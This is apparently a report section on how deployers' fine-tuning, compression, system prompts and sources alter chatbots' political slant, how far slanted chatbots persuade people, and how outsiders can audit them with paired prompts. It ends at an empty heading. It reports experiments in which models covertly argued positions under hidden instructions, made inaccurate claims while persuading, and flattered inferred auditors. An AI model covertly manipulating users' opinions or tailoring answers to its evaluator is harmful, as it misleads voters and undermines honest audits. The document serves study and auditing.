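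Other work suggests that the drift is not specific to one dataset. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on eight datasets for routine tasks such as summarisation and classification, some of them chosen to be politically neutral, and found that fine-tuning significantly affected political test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) trained four models on one political topic at a time and compared their internal activity before and after. It distinguished units that respond to a single topic from "general political neurons" that respond across topics, which would explain how the effects of training on one issue could spread to another. In the newspaper example, a vendor could truthfully say that its training data never mentioned housing, even though training on that data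 had changed what the chatbot writes about the rent cap.

### Compression after the audit

Companies often quantize a model before they deploy it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization involves no new data or instructions, and many companies treat it as purely technical.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even where the overall score stayed the same. Storing weights in 4 bits caused four to six times as many changes as storing them in 8 bits. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% against some groups and fell by up to 14.1% against others, but the average didn't show these changes.

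Researchers disagree about how much compression matters. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that a compressed model gave stereotyped answers to some questions it had answered without bias at full precision, but it also cites earlier studies in which moderate compression left a model's biases largely intact. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) reports that compressed models kept passing short safety tests while introducing stereotypes in 24% to 27% of their open-ended answers, depending on the level of compression. Ferrara acknowledges that whether more compression brings more bias depends on which model scores the answers. The evidence is firmer that multiple-choice questions can miss bias that appears in longer answers.

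All three studies measured stereotypes about social groups, not positions on taxes or rent. Compression could plausibly flip political answers in the same way, since it disturbs answers where the model nearly chose a different one, but this has not yet been shown.

### The same information in the system prompt

Deployers often use the system prompt to tell the model about its audience. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters if this information comes from the deployer or from the user. They used six commercial models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 50 identities, nine of them political. They put the user's identity in either the system prompt or the user's message, then had the model write 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

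For every group described, Neumann and colleagues took the most negative and the least negative description across all audiences and calculated the difference. A large difference means that the model changes its portrait of a group to suit the listener. They then averaged these differences and subtracted the result for user prompts from the result for system prompts:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
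|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

In five of the six models, the portraits varied more when the system prompt stated the user's political identity than when the user did, and this gap was wider in the larger model from each company. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help preserve a status quo that perpetuates inequality and exploitation. For a nationalist, it described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the users stated these identities themselves, both got nearly the same bland paragraph about people who take ideas from left and right.

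In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant. Identities in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the model's default than identities in the user's message did, except with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The comparison isn't as clean as the title suggests. The user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity, whereas the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the difference could come from that extra instruction rather than from placing the identity in the system prompt. Still, a deployer might easily write such an instruction, believing it would make the product friendlier. A newspaper that tells its chatbot to speak to the values of its conservative readers may change the chatbot's answer about rent control without ever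 mentioning the subject.

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts that assigned a left-wing or right-wing role had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, even when the prompts listed nine policy positions. Gemma 2 2B and two small GPT-5 models were exceptions. Adding four political questions with sample answers to the user's message considerably changed the answers of the larger and newer models, especially on economics.

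But Bianchi and colleagues changed the form of the prompt along with its position. They compared a description of a role with a set of worked examples, and examples with yes-or-no answers prepare a model particularly well for a yes-or-no test. Their result for GPT-4.1 also seems at odds with that of Korver and colleagues, who shifted the same model a long way with one sentence in the system prompt. The difference most likely comes from the questions used. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the wording of theirs, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways, which suggests that the models were partly reacting to a familiar questionnaire. A system prompt can clearly change political answers a great deal, but the size of the change depends on the model, the wording and the test, so there is no general figure for auditors to use.

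### Changing only the sources

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) varied the political leaning of the documents they gave the model while keeping the model and prompt fixed. They collected paired liberal and conservative statements on 200 topics and asked four small open-weight models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to neutral questions. The scale runs from −1 (the model always chose the liberal answer) to +1 (it always chose the conservative one).

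Without any documents, Llama 3.1 scored −0.72 and Qwen 2.5 scored −0.80. One document per question from a politically balanced collection brought them to −0.30 and −0.32. The researchers then set the politics of the document in each position of the search results and found that a simple sum predicted the outcome well:

output slant = *b* + *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + …

*E*₁ is the average lean of the documents in first place, *w*₁ is how strongly the model responds to that place, and *b* is the lean that remains when the documents balance out, which is mostly the model's own. On political questions, the formula accounted for 90% to 99% of the variation in combinations it had not been fitted to. The weights differed between models, so two newspapers with identical source lists but different models could get different answers.

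These numbers probably overstate how much sources affect a real product's answers. The prompt told the models to choose an answer based on the documents, and some of the documents did little more than reword the answer options, whereas news articles are messier. Zhao and colleagues also chose questions with no single correct answer, unlike most of the questions reporters asked Truth Search AI.

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave models real left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event, for 1,907 questions, and traced which facts reached the answer. It counted a fact as slanted if only one side reported it and including it could sway a reader, even if it was true. On a sample of 500 questions, eight models repeated between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts. Newer and larger models were no better at leaving them out.

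Lai and colleagues also conclude that models favour facts slanted towards some political sides over others, but the evidence is thin. Four models repeated right-leaning facts 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than centrist ones, and none of these gaps was statistically significant.

In one test, adding a short request for neutrality to the prompt cut the share of slanted facts in Qwen 2's answers from 10.0% to 6.7%. But it also cut the share of unslanted facts that the answers covered from 54% to 43%, and the model repeated slightly more of the slanted facts from left-leaning articles. An instruction to "give both sides" is therefore a poor safeguard for a newspaper's chatbot if eleven of the twelve items in its collection are editorials on the same side of an issue.

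Deployers can change a chatbot's sources and instructions together. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately did both, limiting a GPT-5.1 chatbot to partisan news sites and giving it a partisan system prompt. The combination is realistic for a product, but the experiment can't show how much of the slant came from each change.

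### Whether the original slant survives

The developer's own training has at least two stages, and researchers disagree about which one gives a model its politics. Pretraining comes first, followed by post-training, in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined open datasets and found that they lean left, that models' positions closely track those in the data, and that most models already hold these positions after pretraining. These findings suggest that the slant begins in pretraining and persists through post-training.

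*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about attitudes to China. Before post-training, models from six families were close to neutral. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 from −0.15, statistically no different from neutral, to +2.91 in China's favour. Chinese origin alone doesn't explain this shift, since the finished models from Baichuan and Zhipu were near neutral and post-training made 01.AI's Yi slightly less favourable to China.

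A model's political slant can come from pretraining or from later training, depending on the subject. Opinions about welfare or immigration appear throughout the ordinary text used in pretraining, whereas a company can deliberately train a model late in development to handle a government's sensitive topics in a certain way. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) suggests that the effect of later training also varies by question. Instruction training had a small or moderate effect on most policy questions but reversed the lean on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting. A vendor can often choose between downloading the pretrained version of a model and the finished one, and that choice alone may determine which slants its chatbot inherits.

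Many developers build on Qwen models. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the new fine-tuned models posted in the first half of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were built on Qwen. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 100,000.

Models derived from Chinese ones do not reliably inherit their censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) found only a limited amount of it in the smaller models that DeepSeek had made by distillation (training one model on another's answers). Perplexity deliberately removed it in R1 1776, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes similar research by the AI company CTGT. CTGT told Semafor that financial firms still hesitate to use models with Chinese ancestry, partly because inherited censorship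 might affect answers about topics such as the risks in China's property market. A company may remove refusals about Tiananmen Square without checking whether censorship still affects answers like these.

The same model can give different political answers depending on which company hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from Amazon's hosted copy of R1 did not. On American political questions the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable, and a test limited to American politics would have flagged neither.

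Later training can add a government's slant as well as remove it. In a *Nature* study described by Fortune (2026), researchers took Llama 2 13B, an American model with little or no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers became more favourable to Beijing, so the original developer's nationality is a poor guide to the political slant of a model that someone else has retrained.

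### What a developer's own test covers

Some developers test their models for political bias and publish the method. Anthropic's method is to give the model pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposing political standpoints, then compare how it treats the two requests. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds 3,240 pairs of the same design, covering 60 subject categories and nine task types. A good result would be real evidence about the newspaper's chatbot if the chatbot used the tested version of the model through an API, with a short prompt and no added sources.

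Test results for the original model become weaker evidence with every change downstream. Once the vendor has fine-tuned the model on 62 finance questions, its weights differ from those of the model that was tested. If the vendor also compresses it, the results may hold on average but not on particular questions. The test also didn't include the newspaper's prompt or editorials.

A model that avoids political questions in the developer's test may answer them in the product. Wachter and colleagues found that models straight from the developer often decline to take a side. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Gemma 2 refused to choose an answer to 89% of the political questions when it had no documents, but only 15.5% when it had one. Mistral's refusals fell from 65.5% to zero, and its slant towards the liberal answers grew from −0.225 to −0.32.

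A chatbot's political answers can depend as much on who seems to be asking as on the documents it draws from. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that when six models were given signs that the person asking was conservative, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Signs that the person was progressive moved the answers only slightly further left, perhaps because the models already treat an unidentified questioner as progressive. A developer's score therefore describes how the model answers the kind of person its test implies, who may have little in common with the readers who use a regional newspaper's chatbot.

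The newspaper could use Anthropic's paired prompts, or write its own, to test the finished chatbot with the vendor's weights and the newspaper's system prompt and archive in place. It would have to write the pairs about the rent cap itself, since a national test set is unlikely to cover next month's local ballot.

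## How much an altered chatbot changes people's opinions

The newspaper might find, using paired prompts, that its chatbot argues against the rent cap. It would need an experiment on people to find out whether readers then turn against the cap.

Researchers usually ask participants how much they support a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign people either to talk to a chatbot with a built-in position or to join a comparison group, and ask the same question again afterwards. Suppose support for a rent cap falls from 60 to 54 among people who used the altered chatbot, and from 60 to 59 in the comparison group. The opinion effect is five points against the cap. A news story that breaks during the experiment should affect both groups equally. The first measurement makes the estimate more precise because people's earlier views strongly predict their later ones, but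 the experiment can work without it.

The measured effect means different things depending on the comparison group. If people in that group have no conversation, the effect includes all of the chatbot's influence. If they use the same chatbot without the alteration, the effect comes from the alteration alone, which an auditor of the newspaper's product would want to know.

### Which layer adds the most

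*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, compared several layers in one set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a set position. Participants had to stay for only two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the treatment, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

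The table shows how much further opinions moved when the researchers changed one thing.

| Change | Where it happens | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | Base model | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | Developer's post-training | +3.50 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, with Llama models | Added around the model | +2.32 |
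| The same software with commercial models | Added around the model | +0.63 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | Fine-tuning | +0.26, not significant |
| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | System prompt | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | Prompt, fine-tuning or added software | +0.43 |

The biggest difference came from the developer's post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers predicted a model would gain from a hundred times more computing power. A deployer that uses a model through an API could therefore end up with a more persuasive chatbot after an update it didn't ask for.

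The reply-picking software is the method vendors could use most easily. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so an auditor who compared them with a reference model's would find no difference.

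Ordinary fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost nothing to a model's persuasiveness. The experiments on partisan models showed that fine-tuning can easily change which side a model takes, but this doesn't necessarily make the model better at arguing for that side.

Of the eight persuasion strategies in the prompts, asking for facts and evidence worked best. Some techniques that campaigners regard well, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Most of the successful changes made the model produce more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points.

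Many of those claims were wrong. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was asked for facts and evidence and 78% under other prompts. The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and its arguments no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

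Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most effective settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, and that almost 30% of the chatbot's claims would be inaccurate. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Findings differ somewhat on whether conversation itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to the effect of conversation because it comes from a very large sample. The results on personalisation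 are fairly consistent, since personalisation never added more than one point in Hackenburg and colleagues' UK experiments.

### Candidates, ballot measures and signatures

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate the model favoured rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than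 one percentage point.

The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. They were largest, reaching double digits, among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters have known what they think of Trump for years, but few have a settled view on psychedelics policy. A local rent cap is probably closer to the psychedelics measure in this respect, although the Massachusetts sample was small.

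Vargiu and Nai also note that models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stay factual. This was true in every country and with every model. A deployer could therefore write equally honest prompts for both sides and still get less accurate claims for one of the sides.

Studies from 2026 have mostly confirmed that models can persuade and compared them with other persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, using short videos of human advocates as one comparison. Later researchers cite it as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than the others, so a deployer's choice of supplier may matter even if the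 prompt stays the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Changing people's opinions is different from changing what they do. Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. An auditor who found that the newspaper's chatbot had moved opinion on the rent cap by five points therefore couldn't use that result to estimate how many votes it had changed.

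### Slant without an instruction to persuade

All these models had orders to win people over. Many slanted chatbots have no such orders and simply inherit a lean from their training.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared how chatbots with and without an instruction to argue a political side affected the opinions of 1,523 Americans. For each of four topics, the researchers picked models that had given especially liberal or conservative answers in earlier tests. A participant might get one of these models with a gentle instruction to argue its side, the same model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, a balanced model, or no chatbot. After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported a policy proposal.

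Without an instruction to argue, the models' political lean had no detectable effect on people's opinions (−0.2 percentage points), and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Adding the instruction increased the effect by 10.6 points. In this experiment, a sentence or two in the system prompt had far more effect than the choice between a liberal and a conservative base model.

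This is reassuring about base models, but some slanted products could still change users' opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues measured each model's lean by asking it to play a voter, a legislator or a judge. A model that sounds left-wing in that role may well give a fairly balanced briefing to someone who asks about gun control, in which case the user would have seen little slant. The newspaper's chatbot, with its eleven editorials, could give visibly one-sided answers without any instruction to persuade.

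In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 to consult for help. They created the versions with hidden instructions and didn't tell participants that the model might be biased. In one task, participants looked up obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of first questions asked what the subject was. In five of eight comparisons, the opinions of people who used a partisan version moved significantly towards that version's side, compared with those of people who used the neutral one. The exceptions were Republicans using the conservative version on subjects that conservatives usually support, and members of both parties using the liberal version on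 subjects that liberals usually support. On those liberal subjects, the neutral version had already moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The three versions of the model used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different values, such as security or fairness. An auditor checking for false claims or aggressive rhetoric could easily miss this difference in emphasis.

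The sample was small, the model is now very old and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards. But the participants went to the model for information, so the set-up resembles a branded chatbot more closely than a debate does.

### Writing assistants

A chatbot can also influence people by helping them write. For example, the newspaper might add a tool that completes readers' sentences as they write letters to the editor.

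*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), they were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. Their answers to a survey afterwards moved in the same direction.

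Several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes again moved towards the AI's position and that most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text (Particle.news, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*).

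Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments for the same position. The researchers attribute this to users writing the biased view themselves, since people tend to adopt views they have put into words. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an assistant spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging and extending the ideas on the screen. That could explain why even rejected suggestions have an effect, since a writer has to think about a suggestion to reject it.

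### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried warning people about the assistant's bias, some before they wrote and some afterwards. Neither warning prevented the shift.

Warnings worked much better in chatbot conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model that argued against their views, or in a randomly chosen direction if their views were near the middle. The subject was denser housing and zoning in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions in the second. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by about half (uncertainty range 37% to 60%) and had no significant effect on trust in AI generally.

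The second experiment included something close to a bias label, which identified the side the model would argue for. It worked about as well as the general notice, which is a little surprising. However, this part of the experiment had only 1,216 people across three groups and could have missed a moderate difference.

The two sets of results may differ because of the task. Someone in a debate can discount what the other side says, while someone writing a letter is treating the words as their own. The wording could matter too, since Orchinik and Rand's notice warned of a motive to persuade and a more ordinary disclaimer about AI mistakes might do less. Noticing the bias unaided doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of people with a partisan model recognised that it was biased, and they moved about as much as those who didn't. (The researchers didn't assign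 people to notice, so this comparison is weak.)

A newspaper could put Orchinik and Rand's notice above its chatbot now, but a deployer that had altered its chatbot on purpose would have little reason to do so.

### What happens in ordinary use

Sceptics reasonably object that nearly all of this evidence comes from paying people to discuss politics with a model once, for several minutes, and asking for their opinions straight away. People who use chatbots at home mostly ask about other things, can leave when they like, and hear from many other sources before they vote. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call people's willingness to sit through such conversations a critical bottleneck.

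Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the objection in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with an extra paragraph in its system prompt. This instructed the model to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but only briefly, at most once per conversation and where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the unaltered chatbot, and at the end 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

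Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as an imaginary ballot measure. The hidden persuasion changed the vote by one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

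Most of the time the subject never came up. The altered chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. The following formula separates how many people a message reaches from how much it moves them:

average effect on all users = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

The extra paragraph raised the share of people who saw the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still far below 0.36, so limited exposure explains only part of the gap. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument saw it more often but didn't change their minds any more than others did.

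The hidden campaign also made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other users.

This is the best evidence so far on a covert change to a general-purpose chatbot, and it should lower most people's estimate of the danger. But it applies less well to the newspaper. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. A newspaper's readers are on a news site, possibly because they want to know about the ballot, and Aftonbladet's election chatbot received many questions. When users have already brought up the election, a deployer that wants to influence the vote doesn't need to steer the conversation towards it.

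A smaller experiment on the same service is closer to that situation. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Social media isn't a ballot measure, and the researchers had told people what to talk about. But if the newspaper's prompt did contain a hidden line against the rent cap, this experiment is probably a better guide than either headline figure to how that line affected readers who asked about the cap.

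The interface also affected how many users saw basic income mentioned. After five weeks only a third of the altered chatbot's users had, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested conversation topics on the home page. The share rose to 60% in the remaining three weeks. Branded chatbots such as DeeperDive already suggest questions to readers, and whoever writes those suggestions can decide how often a contested subject comes up.

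Other differences between the experiment and real use could make the real effect larger or smaller. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and told them that they might see persuasive material. They also deliberately kept the instruction mild and didn't train the model to persuade or give it biased sources. Every version of the chatbot could show citations, so the experiment didn't test whether links make a slanted answer more convincing. During a real campaign, leaflets and advertisements would compete with the chatbot, and the people most interested in asking about politics are often the hardest to persuade. A one-point shift, if real, would still be enough to decide a close vote.

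### Measuring the effect in a live product

None of these trials was run in a live white-label product. Velez and colleagues came closest, and were able to because they owned the service, wrote its prompt and kept its logs.

An auditor of the newspaper's chatbot would need two versions that differ only in the suspect layer. If that layer is the system prompt, the newspaper can easily make the second version by deleting a sentence. If it is the fine-tuning, the vendor would have to run the original model alongside its own. The software would have to assign each reader to one version at random and keep them on it, and the auditor would need to survey consenting readers before and after they used the chatbot. The auditor could check the logs to see who had asked about the rent cap and what the chatbot told them.

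Detecting such an effect would also take a lot of readers. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, and their result only just reached statistical significance. Judging by their margin of error, an auditor would need about 5,600 completed surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a standard two-sided test. Detecting a one-point change in votes would take around 37,000. Recruitment is also hard: the researchers emailed 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423. USA Today could perhaps find enough people, but a regional newspaper with a month until the ballot almost certainly couldn't.

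The tenants' group could run a cruder test without anyone's permission. It could recruit participants, randomly assign half to ask the newspaper's chatbot about the rent cap and half to ask a neutral one, and then compare their views. A few hundred people might be enough to detect a large effect. The test would measure the effect on people who were asked to use the chatbot, and it wouldn't show which layer caused that effect. To estimate the effect on the whole readership, the group would still need to know what share of readers ask about the cap, and only the newspaper and its vendor have that figure.

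## Testing a live chatbot for political slant from the outside

The tenants' group can also test the chatbot for slant without anyone's permission. In a black-box audit, testers use only the questions they send to a system and the answers they get back. From these they can tell whether the chatbot has a slant and roughly how large it is, but usually not which layer produced it.

### A pair of prompts about the rent cap

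The group should choose its questions before it sees any answers, because testers who choose afterwards tend to keep the questions that produced a striking reply. It would want one set about the cap and another about other local disputes, such as a bypass or a school closure, because a chatbot that is slanted only on the cap has a different problem from one that is slanted the same way on everything.

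Each question then becomes two prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides. They should match in length, tone and difficulty. Here is one pair with invented answers, scored from 0 (a refusal) to 4 (everything a willing advocate would have written):

| Prompt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short letter to the council arguing that the rent cap will help our town | One argument for the cap, then two sentences on why economists doubt it | 2 |
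| Write a short letter to the council arguing that the rent cap will hurt our town | Three arguments against the cap and no objections | 4 |

The gap for this pair is 2 − 4 = −2. A negative gap means the chatbot gave the cap's opponents more help.

Chance affects the wording of every answer, so the group should send each prompt perhaps five times, always in a new conversation, and average the scores. It then averages the gaps over all the pairs about the cap and works out a margin of error:

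slant = average gap over *n* pairs

margin of error = 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. With 40 pairs, an average gap of −0.6 and an *s* of 1.2, the margin is 0.37, so the plausible range runs from −0.97 to −0.23. This range excludes zero, so the group could fairly report a slant against the cap. The *n* in the formula has to be the number of pairs, not the number of answers (400), because the five replies to each prompt mostly repeat one another. Counting them separately would make the result look far more certain than it is.

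Paired requests let an auditor compare how the chatbot treats two people who want opposite things, without deciding what a perfectly neutral paragraph about rent control would contain. This works well for disputes about values but badly for disputes about facts. A chatbot should treat a request for a letter saying that the 2020 election was stolen differently from a request for one saying that it wasn't, and an auditor who scored the difference as slant would be penalising accuracy. Equal refusals also produce a gap of zero, so the auditor needs to report the refusal rate separately.

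### Questionnaires, free answers and who rates them

Many earlier audits used questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible replies, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Questionnaires are cheap, and they let researchers place the chatbot on the same chart as politicians. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests and mapped the answers along two political dimensions (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Local statements are better than an American quiz because a newspaper's readers vote on local questions.

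Paul Röttger and colleagues raised the main objection to this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Models often decline to pick an option, so researchers add instructions that force them to. Röttger's team found that the answers changed with the instruction used to force a choice, with small changes in wording, and when the models could reply freely. A reader who asks whether the rent cap would help tenants gets several paragraphs, which a forced "agree" may summarize poorly.

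Forced-choice questions still have some use because they can reveal a lean that an audit of free answers alone would miss. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* imagines a model that always gives arguments from both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it has to choose. Some users do ask a chatbot to choose for them.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, Andrew Hall of Stanford University and a colleague wrote more than two dozen questions that people might ask a chatbot. They then asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether the chatbots' open-ended answers seemed slanted. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning bias, according to Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school. Because the parties agreed, the result doesn't depend on the researchers' own idea of the centre. However, the ratings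 measure perceived slant, and people may well rate an accurate but unwelcome fact as slanted. Recruiting a new panel for every version of a chatbot would also cost more than most auditors can pay.

Developers have mostly used other AI models to rate the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some emotionally charged in one political direction. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic published its paired-prompt test a month later. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it.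 The grader checks whether the model engages equally with both requests, whether its answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, and how often it refuses.

The two tests can rate the same product differently. A chatbot that wrote a one-sided letter for whoever asked would do well on Anthropic's main measure but might score worse on OpenAI's for amplifying the user's view. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported. Anthropic published its materials as *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so a small auditor can borrow the method, but a developer or vendor can also train a model on the published prompts.

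### How the Washington Post's result depended on its set-up

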